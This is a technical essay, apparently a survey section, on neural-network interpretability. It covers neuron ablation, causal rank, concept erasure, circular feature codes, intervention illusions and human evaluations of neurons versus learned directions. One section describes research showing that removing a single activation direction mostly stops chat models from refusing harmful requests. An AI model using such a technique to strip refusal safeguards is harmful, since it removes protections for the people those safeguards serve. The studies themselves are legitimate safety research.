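Some language models depend heavily on one neuron for a particular distinction. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues swapped the value of a single MLP neuron in layer 18 between matching true and false statements. The swap removed 52.7% of the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. The other three models needed two neurons for a similar effect. A swap is stronger than a removal because it supplies the opposite signal. If the effect is proportional to the change in the neuron's value, setting the Llama neuron to its neutral value would remove only about a quarter of the difference. That would still be a large effect for one neuron. However, the neuron directly promotes words such as "true" and "yes", so it may represent the answer more than the truth of the statement.

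Other large effects are weaker evidence about concepts. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, a December 2025 study, found five neurons whose removal made LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, output nothing but end-of-sentence tokens. InstructBLIP, a comparable model, collapsed only after at least 1,200 neurons were removed. The same five neurons caused LLaVA's collapse for all ten object categories tested, and for text alone. They are essential to the model's operation, but that is no reason to think they represent any of those objects.

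*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, an October 2025 study, identified four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models. Removing any one, two or three of them did mild damage, but removing all four increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by five to six orders of magnitude. This suggests that the neurons act as backups for one another, since any one of the four is enough to prevent the large increase, although the study describes the effect as cooperation.

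### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it while everything else remains. It is sufficient, within a given set of units, if the behaviour survives when the researcher removes all the others in the set. Ordinary single-unit ablation tests only necessity. The two properties can come apart in a set of 100 units:

| Arrangement | After removing one unit | With only one unit left |
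|---|---|---|
| Each unit carries a hundredth of the signal | 99% of the signal remains | 1% of the signal remains |
| Each unit carries a full copy, and the next layer uses the largest | The whole signal remains | The whole signal remains |
| The next layer responds only if all 100 units are active | No response | No response |
| One unit carries the whole signal | No signal, if that unit is the one removed | The whole signal, if that unit is the one left |

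A unit can therefore be necessary without carrying the whole concept by itself, as in the third row, or carry the whole concept without being necessary, as in the second. Only the unit in the last row is both necessary and sufficient. Real units may fall between these cases. The Llama neuron has a large effect on true/false answers, but nearly half of the difference between right and wrong answers remains when the neuron has the opposite value.

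When a concept seems to be distributed, the most informative result is that removing its direction has a large effect while removing any single unit has a small one. Oskin's function/content distinction fits this pattern, at least for the one unit tested. But the same result could occur if many units carry copies of the signal or if each carries a small share of it. The result also doesn't show whether the layer's whole contribution lies in a few dimensions or many. Determining that requires measuring rank.

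## Measuring how many dimensions a computation needs

Rank can distinguish many copies of a few signals from many different signals, because a copy adds no new dimension. Oskin based a test on this idea in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, the study that found the 21-unit clause-boundary pattern.

### A model made of logical units

Like Oskin's earlier logical model, this one has 125 million parameters, 12 layers and a residual stream with 768 coordinates. Its feed-forward units also combine two values between 0 and 1, A and B. An intersection unit multiplies A by B, so it is strongly active only if both are high. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09.

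During training, penalties push A and B towards 0 or 1 and discourage them from settling on a constant. The model also learns how much of an ordinary activation function to mix into each unit, and the logical part ends up with an average weight of 0.81.

Removing any one intersection unit left the loss almost unchanged, with a median change of about zero. Removing all the intersection units from every layer raised the loss by 0.65 nats, which roughly halves the probability the model typically gives the correct token.

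### Adding a block back a few dimensions at a time

Take the intersection units in one layer as a block. For each token, the block adds a vector c to the residual stream. Oskin removed this vector and added back an approximation of rank r, which can vary along only r directions. The standard way to build one is singular value decomposition. It finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of how strongly the block's contributions vary along them, and keeps the first r:

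cᵣ = (c · v₁)v₁ + (c · v₂)v₂ + … + (c · vᵣ)vᵣ

The share of the damage that this repairs is

(L_removed − Lᵣ) / (L_removed − L_full)

where L_full is the loss of the intact model, L_removed the loss without the block, and Lᵣ the loss with the approximation in its place. If these are 3.00, 3.20 and 3.01, the approximation repairs 0.19 of 0.20, or 95%. The causal rank is the smallest r that reaches a chosen share.

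Copies of a signal do not increase the rank. If every unit's activation is a multiple of one signal s, then c is s times a fixed weighted sum of the units' output vectors. So c always lies on one line, even if a thousand units have different output vectors.

In layer 0, four dimensions restored 95% of the block's effect. Oskin concludes that the block computes only a handful of distinct signals, which he calls operators. Layers 9 and 10 needed a rank of about 256, a third of the residual stream's width. The causal rank rose steadily with depth, and the number of units per operator fell from 183 to 14.

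The figure of 256 may overstate how many dimensions the model needs. Suppose a block writes along 100 strong directions that later layers do not use and one weak direction that they do. If the approximation adds directions from strongest to weakest, it captures nothing that later layers use until r reaches 101, even though the weak direction alone would be enough.

### Why a high rank does not show a distributed code

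Oskin treats the late layers' high rank as the mark of a distributed code, but this inference is incomplete. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents four independent concepts, a, b, c and d, of equal strength. In a local code, each neuron carries one concept. In a distributed code, the neurons might carry these mixtures:

- 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c + 0.5d
- 0.5a − 0.5b + 0.5c − 0.5d
- 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.5c − 0.5d
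- 0.5a − 0.5b − 0.5c + 0.5d

The two codes are rotations of each other, so they have the same rank. They differ in how well a single neuron matches a concept:

| Code | Rank | Correlation of a with its best neuron |
|---|---|---|
| All four neurons copy a | 1 | 1 |
| Each neuron carries its own concept | 4 | 1 |
| Each neuron mixes all four concepts | 4 | 0.5 |

Even in the mixed code, a alone has rank 1, because its contribution to the activations is always a multiple of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Any concept that a network encodes along one direction also has rank 1, however many neurons that direction involves. A high block rank is therefore evidence that the block carries many independent signals, but each signal could still have its own unit.

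### How well single units match

To fill this gap, Oskin measured how closely the best single unit tracked each operator. In layer 0, the correlations were above 0.9. Together with the low rank, this is good evidence of redundancy. In layers 9 and 10, each operator drew on 15 to 40 units. The best unit's correlation with the operator was only 0.4 to 0.7, so it accounted for 16% to 49% of the operator's variation.

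The late correlations don't show whether the code is distributed, because a decomposition into perpendicular directions can mix several concepts in one operator. If one unit carries concept a and another carries concept b with equal strength, the decomposition may return a + b and a − b. Each of these has a correlation of 0.71 with the unit it matches best. An equal mixture of six such concepts gives 0.41. So correlations between 0.4 and 0.7 could come from a distributed code or from operators that mix a few local concepts.

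Choosing the concepts in advance avoids this problem. Oskin labelled tokens by five surface properties and compared the best intersection unit in layer 10 with the best linear combination of the whole block. The score is the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random token with the property above a random token without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Property of the token | AUC of the block's combination | AUC of the best unit | Block's advantage |
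|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Piece that starts a word | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Punctuation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Digit | 0.94 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Newline | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.03 |

A single unit represents newlines, even in a layer with a causal rank of about 256, and the same is very nearly true of digits. The evidence for a single unit is weaker for the other three properties. The best linear combination of the whole block should do at least as well as the best unit, because it could put all its weight on that unit. The fitted combination does worse for newlines and digits, so the fitting procedure did not find the best combination for new text. The block's true advantage on the other three properties may therefore be larger than the table shows.

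The clause-boundary operator is the best candidate for a distributed concept. It responds to words such as "But", "If" and "When" and to the punctuation of reported speech. None of its 21 units reproduces it, it has a small but real effect on the loss, and its output does not promote any particular token. However, Oskin named it after seeing what activated it, and the AUC comparison covers only surface properties. The operator might combine a unit for "But" with another for "If". A more direct test would be to label clause boundaries independently and compare the best unit with the whole block.

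All these results come from one training run of one small model with an unusual architecture. The penalties on A and B favour decisive, selective units, which may make surface properties easier to find in single units than in other models. Oskin thinks an ordinary transformer plausibly has the same structure, but did not run the rank test on one. The task does not determine how widely a concept is spread, since a further training penalty in the same study changed the spread without reducing the model's performance.

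### Directions with high variance and little effect

In every layer of Oskin's model, one direction held 74% to 90% of the variance in the block's activations, and a single unit reproduced it perfectly. But at layer 10, a rank-1 approximation repaired only 3.7% of the damage. When Oskin first searched for important units by activation strength, he found only this dominant direction.

Variance measures how widely activations spread along a direction, but the effect of that spread also depends on the later layers. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.01 and the second by 1. The first direction accounts for 99% of the variance, but its effect on the next layer is only a tenth as large as the second's.

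Ordinary models show the same mismatch. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the highest-variance directions of GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8. Eight directions held about 95% of the variance, but keeping only those raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441, an increase of 4.3 nats in the loss. Keeping 256 directions, with about 99.9% of the variance, still left perplexity at 145. Salfati explains this by treating a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. But he also found that small disturbances had roughly the same effect along all 768 directions. Importance would then follow variance, so the formula does not explain the result. The effects of removing a direction entirely may not be proportional to those of a small disturbance.

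A controlled experiment shows that a low-variance signal can matter as much as a high-variance one. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two properties of its input, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. It classified both perfectly on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, although the final step used both in the same way. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard property first, so part of it came from the order of learning. If language models behave similarly, abstract concepts could easily end up among the low-variance directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the study behind these results, warns that sparse autoencoders may neglect such concepts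 because their training rewards reconstructing high-variance signals.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a dictionary's high reconstruction score can hide large errors. In the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. If this direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the fraction of the remaining variance that the dictionary misses is about 1/(1 − w) times the fraction of the total variance that it misses. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

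Ranking dictionary entries by the damage from removing them did not solve the problem. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most damaging entries had no match in a dictionary trained from another random start. Several entries together reconstructed the dominant direction, and their components in other directions cancelled. Removing one entry upset this cancellation and disturbed the model. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the dictionary, 73% to 99.5% of the top entries in the affected models had a match. Oskin's dominant mode might have a similar origin, but he measured it in the activations of one block rather than in the residual stream.

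A dominant direction is sometimes useful. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the top direction at one layer of LLaMA-7B-Chat mainly changed the format of the model's answers. Without that direction, the model answered directly and usually kept the same content.

### Rank in ordinary language models

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a similar restoration test on Llama-3.1-8B. They set the activations at layer 15 to zero, then restored them a few directions at a time, in order of size. Recovering 99% of the lost performance took 95.3% of the 4,096 dimensions for the MLP's output and 96.9% for the residual stream, but only 39.1% for the attention output.

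The MLP result is consistent with the high rank Oskin found in late layers, but the numbers are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues restored a whole MLP and required a higher share of the loss. They also report this test for only one layer, so it can't show whether causal rank rises with depth.

Evidence about depth is mixed, and most of it concerns variance or compression instead of causal rank:

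- Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained nine ordinary models of the same size as his logical one. In the five that trained successfully, the residual stream had about ten effective dimensions in the middle layers and at least seventy at the last.
- *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) found an effective rank of 376 for the very first feed-forward block of a Pythia model, but only 1 for an early block of GPT-2. Early layers are therefore not always simple.
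- *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) reduced the width of attention heads in LLaMA-3-8B from 128 to 1. Doing this to four deep layers together raised perplexity from 4.41 to 4.72, while doing it to layer 2 alone raised it to 6.02.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on what the approximation has to preserve. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 97, where sums wrap around to 0 after 96, and reduced the rank of the networks' weight matrices. In a network with 128 hidden units, the number of directions needed to preserve 99% of its accuracy fell from 119 to 65 as training continued. But keeping its outputs within 10% of their original values took about 122 directions at both points in training.

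The accuracy count fell because the gap between the correct answer's score and the others had grown, so the outputs could change more before the network made a mistake. In a one-layer transformer, by contrast, the number of directions needed to preserve the outputs did fall, from 27–53 per matrix to 8–13. Oskin's loss-based measure is stricter than counting correct answers, but it still allows changes that don't affect the correct token's probability.

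The rank over a whole dataset can also be high when the computation for each behaviour is simple. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examined models that report where in a text a researcher has injected a concept. Removing five leading directions from one attention pathway harmed these reports almost as much as removing the pathway's entire contribution. Removing ten directions instead of five changed the probability of a correct report by less than one percentage point. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, likewise found that eight neurons or attention channels could be enough to produce an ordinary model's next token when he zeroed all the others at that position. Different tokens can use different components, so the rank over many tokens can be far higher than the number of components needed for any one token.

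### Erasing a single concept

The rank of a block counts everything the block contributes. To find out how many dimensions a single concept occupies, a researcher can remove directions until the concept is no longer readable. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does this by removing one probe's direction in each round, but the number of rounds can exceed the number of dimensions the concept occupies.

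Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and its average activation is (0.5, 0.5) for plural nouns and (−0.5, −0.5) for singular ones. The activations also contain unrelated noise, with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best linear probe relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate, with weights proportional to (0.25, 1). Removing that direction leaves the perpendicular one, (0.97, −0.24), along which the two averages still differ by 0.73, so INLP needs a second round. Removing the direction between the two averages, (0.71, 0.71), makes the averages equal in one step.

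*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that some linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation differs between classes. Erasing a two-way distinction from linear probes therefore never requires removing more than one direction, and erasing a distinction among k classes requires removing at most k − 1. When INLP removes dozens of directions for grammatical number, that count reflects how INLP works more than how the model represents number. Removing many directions can also damage the model for unrelated reasons, so *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2021) compares INLP with removing the same number of random directions.

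A representation can still contain a concept after linear erasure. Suppose singular nouns always have a value of 0 along some direction, and plural nouns have values of 1 and −1 equally often. Both averages are 0, so linear probes fail, but a probe that squares the value distinguishes singular from plural perfectly. A later nonlinear layer could do the same.

### One direction for refusal, or several

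Refusal is a complex behaviour that seems to depend on one direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction throughout the residual stream mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

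This shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but the model might represent refusal along others too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions using gradients instead of averages. They found cone-shaped, multidimensional regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal.

A researcher can find many directions that affect refusal even if refusal depends on only one dimension of the activations. Suppose later layers use only the component along (1, 0, 0) to determine refusal. Moving the activations one unit along either (0.8, 0.6, 0) or (0.8, 0, 0.6) then raises the refusal score by 0.8. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that are independent under intervention, meaning that removing one leaves the model's activations along the other unchanged. The two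 directions in the example would fail this test because they overlap. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that pass, which is stronger evidence for more than one mechanism.

Some of these dimensions may belong to different concepts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction that affects whether a model judges a request to be harmful and another that makes it refuse without changing that judgement. Both influence refusals, so a researcher who defines the concept by that behaviour alone would count them as dimensions of the same concept.

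### Circles and helices

Some concepts need more than one dimension because their values do not form a line. Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, with day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and Monday as day 0. The first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Other directions can give all seven days different values, but none turns "one day later" into a consistent step along a line. In the plane, "one day later" is always the same rotation, including the step from Sunday to Monday.

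In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months as circles. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They then tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing the position on the circle changed the models' answers as expected, so the models were using the circles.

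Numbers can have an even more elaborate code. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent whole numbers on a helix with nine coordinates. One coordinate grows with the number. The other eight repeat, with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, although the sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number.

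Ablating a single direction can badly underestimate how much a model relies on such a code. Removing the first coordinate of the weekday circle leaves the second, whose values from Monday to Sunday are 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78. These values are all different, so the model could still distinguish the days. If its answers barely changed, a researcher might wrongly conclude that it did not use the circle.

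"Dimension" also has two meanings. The circle has a linear dimension of 2 because it spans a plane, but an intrinsic dimension of 1 because a single angle specifies any point on it. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) measured both for language models of different widths. The linear dimension grew in proportion to the width, while the intrinsic dimension stayed about the same. A rank of 256 could therefore come from far fewer than 256 underlying quantities if the model represents them along curves.

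A circular plot does not prove that a model uses a circular code, because principal component analysis, the usual way to find high-variance directions, can produce oscillating components from data that does not oscillate. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) cites several such cases. Interventions like those of Engels and colleagues are better evidence because they test whether changing the position on the circle changes the model's answers to match.

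### Illusions in subspace interventions

Interventions can mislead too. To test a direction v, a researcher can run the model on two inputs and copy the value along v from one run to the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this can change the model's output as expected even when the model does not normally use v.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value equals x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

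Another choice is v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves the third value unchanged. For x = 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for x = −1 they are (−1, 0, −1). Copying the value along v from the second run to the first produces (0, −1, 1). The output is then 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, exactly as if the network had received x = −1. The intervention works because it uses information in the first value to activate a normally dormant pathway through the second.

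Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must name the person who receives something. They also argue that similar directions are likely to be common and may explain why researchers can edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them.

Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. A direction that combines a part with no effect and a normally dormant part need not be a mistake, so rejecting every such direction would also discard good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

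The toy network still shows that one successful swap is not enough to establish that a model carries a concept along a direction. A simple check is to swap a larger space that contains the direction. In the toy network, swapping both of the first two values in full produces (−1, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1, even though copying only along v, which lies within those two coordinates, has a large effect. When this happens in a real model, the intervention is probably activating a pathway that the model does not normally use for the concept. If swapping the larger space does change the output, the direction may still be wrong, so the researcher also has to separate the part of v that later weights map to zero from the part that affects their output. If the model does carry the concept along v, copying only the part that affects their output should preserve most of the effect.

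## Human and automated comparisons of neurons with other directions

Interventions can show that a model uses a direction, but a person may still not know what the direction represents. Researchers often prefer learned directions to neurons because the directions seem easier to understand. Several teams have tested this by asking people or other language models to work out what a given neuron or direction responds to.

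*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct human comparison. Its March 2026 version reports three online experiments with 481 recruits, 392 of whom completed the task successfully.

### Matching an image to a unit

The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and 80 neurons from each. In every trial, a participant saw two panels of nine images. The images on the right strongly activated a unit and those on the left barely activated it. Two new images appeared between the panels, and the participant had to choose the one that matched the right-hand panel. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

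Colin and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of visual coherence, meaning how easily people can see a common pattern in a unit's top images and recognise it in a new one. The choice should be easy if all nine images on the right contain stripes, and harder if some contain stripes and others contain dogs' ears.

Each participant saw either neurons or dictionary elements, which are directions that Colin and colleagues fitted to the layer's activations. To find an element to compare with a neuron, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and recorded the activity of its whole layer. This gave a table A, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table as

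A ≈ ZDᵀ

where each column of D is a dictionary element, a pattern of activity over the layer's neurons, and Z gives the amount of each element in each image. Neither may contain negative numbers, which suits activations that have passed through a ReLU.

Suppose three images produce the activations (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Two elements, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), reproduce them exactly. The first image's activations equal the first element, the second image's are twice the first element, and the third image's equal the second element. The middle neuron responds to all three images, but each element responds mainly to one kind of image.

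Colin and colleagues fitted ten dictionary elements per neuron and kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. A random choice might have selected noise. Choosing the element most important to the classifier would have favoured the dictionary, because they had not chosen the neurons by importance.

The dictionary probably still has an advantage, because it is fitted to patterns that recur across images and the neuron is not. Each dictionary also describes only the images that strongly activate one neuron. A dictionary fitted to a layer's activity on all kinds of images might do better or worse.

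### Accuracy with and without category clues

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes find the answer without understanding the unit. For example, if the left-hand images were mostly monkeys, participants could rule out the new image of a monkey. For the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose left-hand images from the same object categories as those on the right, or from broader categories when they could not find enough matches. They judged this control only partly successful.

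| Experiment | Model | Category control | Dictionary elements | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Participants did significantly better with dictionary elements than with neurons in all three experiments. The advantage in ResNet50 was larger with the control than without it, so guessing by category is unlikely to explain the advantage. But participants were still right about neurons more than three-quarters of the time, which means many neurons also have recognisable top images.

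Accuracy for dictionary elements rose with depth (the correlation was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16). For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the dictionary's advantage grows in deeper layers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the advantage itself, because with about 80 units per group, the difference between 0.38 and 0.24 in VGG16 could easily be due to chance.

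### A ranking that depends on the basis

The choice of basis also affected whether one model looked more interpretable than the other. With dictionary elements, participants did better on ResNet50 (85.1%) than on VGG16 (81.5%). With neurons, their scores on ResNet50 (76.2%) and VGG16 (77.1%) did not differ significantly.

Switching basis therefore changes the gap between the models by 4.5 percentage points. The confidence intervals of the four scores imply a margin of error of about 3 points for that change, so differences between participants probably don't explain it. The intervals don't reflect uncertainty from the choice of units, so another 80 neurons might give a different result.

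Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50's patterns are spread over more neurons, so that testing neurons underestimates it. To measure this, they calculate an axis-alignment score for each dictionary element d in a layer of p neurons:

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the element's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. In a layer of four neurons, an element that uses one neuron scores 1, an even mixture of two scores 0.59, and an even mixture of all four scores 0.

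The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, an element spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, and one spread over 86 would score 0.45. So the typical element is far from any single neuron in both models, and only slightly further in ResNet50.

Colin and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign of greater superposition. Superposition could explain the score, but a rotated local code would also score low, even with no more concepts than neurons. Two models are also too few to show that axis alignment causes the difference in ranking.

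The matching task has a more serious problem. The task comes from earlier work on neurons, including *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which compared nine image models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it for two of the nine, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. These reveal almost nothing about the unit, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Participants could evidently use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the answers.

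ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the original task, 83% to 80%. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 more than 26 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 ranks higher relative to baseline.

Nobody has measured such a baseline for VGG16 or for the dictionary elements. The category control should reduce the problem, but with dictionary elements ResNet50 leads VGG16 by only 3.6 points, less than the difference between the two known baselines, so it is uncertain whether ResNet50 is the more interpretable model. Part of the change in ranking could even arise because the weakly activating images contain different clues for neurons than for dictionary elements.

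### What coherent images leave open

The matching task measures how coherent a unit's top images look to people. A coherent direction might still have no effect on the model's output, or might be an artifact of the fitting procedure rather than a unit of the model.

Colin and colleagues checked whether the classifiers use the directions that participants judged. They estimated each unit's importance to the classifier's decisions by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as the activation changes. Dictionary elements and their paired neurons were about equally important in ResNet50, and the elements were slightly more important in VGG16. Participants were therefore not judging directions that the classifiers ignore.

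The check is still a weak test of whether a direction is the right one. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 2, and the class score equals the first neuron's activation and ignores the second. The first neuron's importance is 2 × 1 = 2. The direction (0.71, 0.71) has an activation of 2.83 and a gradient of 0.71, so its importance is also 2, even though its second component has no effect on the score. The check also doesn't establish that the pattern people noticed is what influences the decision, which would require intervening on the pattern itself.

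The selection of images is another limitation. For neurons, the nine reference images came from the 150 images that activated the neuron most strongly, the top 0.3% of the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for dogs, which appear in 1% of images, and 5 for cars, which appear in 5%. Its top 150 images all show dogs, so it looks perfectly coherent, but cars produce about 70% of its total activation.

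*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* describes a way to test a label across all inputs. Showing people a uniform sample would be expensive because most inputs are uninformative, so the method selects the most informative ones and corrects for that selection. This cuts the cost by a factor of about 30.

People may also feel that they understand a unit when they don't. In the 2026 study, Colin and colleagues showed participants what activated a dictionary entry and asked them to click where it would respond in a new image. Other participants described the entry in words and rated their confidence. Among six vision transformers, people were most confident about entries from DINOv2, but the clicks for that model were the least accurate. The clicking task also gives participants no wrong answer to rule out. However, the study tested only dictionary entries, so it doesn't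 show how they compare with neurons.

The advantage of dictionary elements is consistent with Network Dissection, which found fewer interpretable units after a random rotation. Neurons can be more interpretable than random directions but less interpretable than directions fitted to the data.

### Principal components in AlexNet

A simpler fitted basis can also do better than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The goal was to find explanations that people could understand and that were complete, meaning that they accurately reflect what the network does.

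In the user study, the researchers took points from low to high along each neuron or component and found image patches whose activations were close to each point. The patches form a strip that should change gradually from left to right. Twenty-two participants saw each strip in order and shuffled, and were asked to pick the version with a coherent transition. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

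These strips cover a unit's whole range, so they avoid the problem of looking only at top images. However, the first component varies at least as much as any neuron by construction, so its strip may be easier to order simply because its two ends differ more. Comparing neurons and components with similar variance would help separate this effect from a real difference in meaning.

Dey and colleagues measured completeness in two ways. The first was the share of a layer's variance that a set of units accounts for. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, whereas it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. That is only somewhat fewer than the 3,277 neurons it would take if all 4,096 in the layer varied equally.

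The result shows that much of the layer's activity is shared between neurons. But principal components capture as much variance as possible by definition, so neurons could not have done better. Variance is also an unreliable guide to importance, as the results for GPT-2's residual stream illustrate.

The second measure is better evidence that the network uses the components. Dey and colleagues removed components or neurons one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and measured the classifier's accuracy. In most layers, removing components lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. But each leading component also carries more of the layer's activity than one neuron does. The comparison shows that a few components can matter more than a few neurons, but not that each component represents one concept.

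### Facts in language models

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison between MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder entries in two Gemma 2 language models, using simple facts such as the official language of a region. Other researchers had trained the autoencoders on several parts of these models.

Each unit's interpretability was scored using the language model GPT-4o-mini, which was given the three facts that activated the unit most out of a sample of 20. GPT-4o-mini interpreted the unit and then predicted the unit's activation on six other facts, three that activated it strongly and three chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Entries from the residual stream after the MLP scored about 0.6, roughly four times the score for neurons.

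A correlation over six facts is noisy for any one unit, although averaging over many units reduces the noise. Half of the facts come from the top of the unit's range, so the score favors descriptions of its strongest responses, much as the matching task does with images.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the units affect the model's answers. Removing the selected residual-stream entries lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, nearly twice the reduction from removing neurons. This is more relevant to use than the interpretability score, but there are several problems with the comparison:

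- Removing an entry also replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation. If the approximation alone lowers the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 and removing the entry lowers it further to 0.2, the measured loss is 60%, although removing the entry accounts for a loss of only 50% from 0.4.
- The residual stream contains contributions from all earlier blocks, while a neuron belongs to one MLP. Entries from MLP activations are a closer match for neurons. They had a slightly smaller effect than the residual-stream entries, but still a larger one than neurons.
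- Chen and colleagues chose neurons by estimating their influence on the answer, and chose entries by how active they were.

The researchers also varied the share of facts about five chosen relations, such as a person's employer. When none of the facts concerned those relations, the dictionary entries associated with them were almost inactive, but the corresponding neurons remained active. Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep most entries at zero, so some of this contrast comes from the method. The result shows that researchers can find selective units in the dictionary, but not that the model itself separates the facts this way.

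### Automated scores on random networks

If an interpretability score measures what a model has learned, it should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained models and to versions with random weights. A language model then described each dictionary entry from the text that activated it most, and used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were tokens that activated the entry.

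In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that tokens no longer had consistent embeddings. The scores then fell nearly to chance. In smaller models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage, so training does sometimes affect the score.

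One possible reason is that a random network preserves structure in its input. Suppose an embedding is a sum of a few concept directions, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which has new directions but the same few active concepts. A dictionary trained on the result could therefore contain an entry for a particular word, and such an entry is easy to describe.

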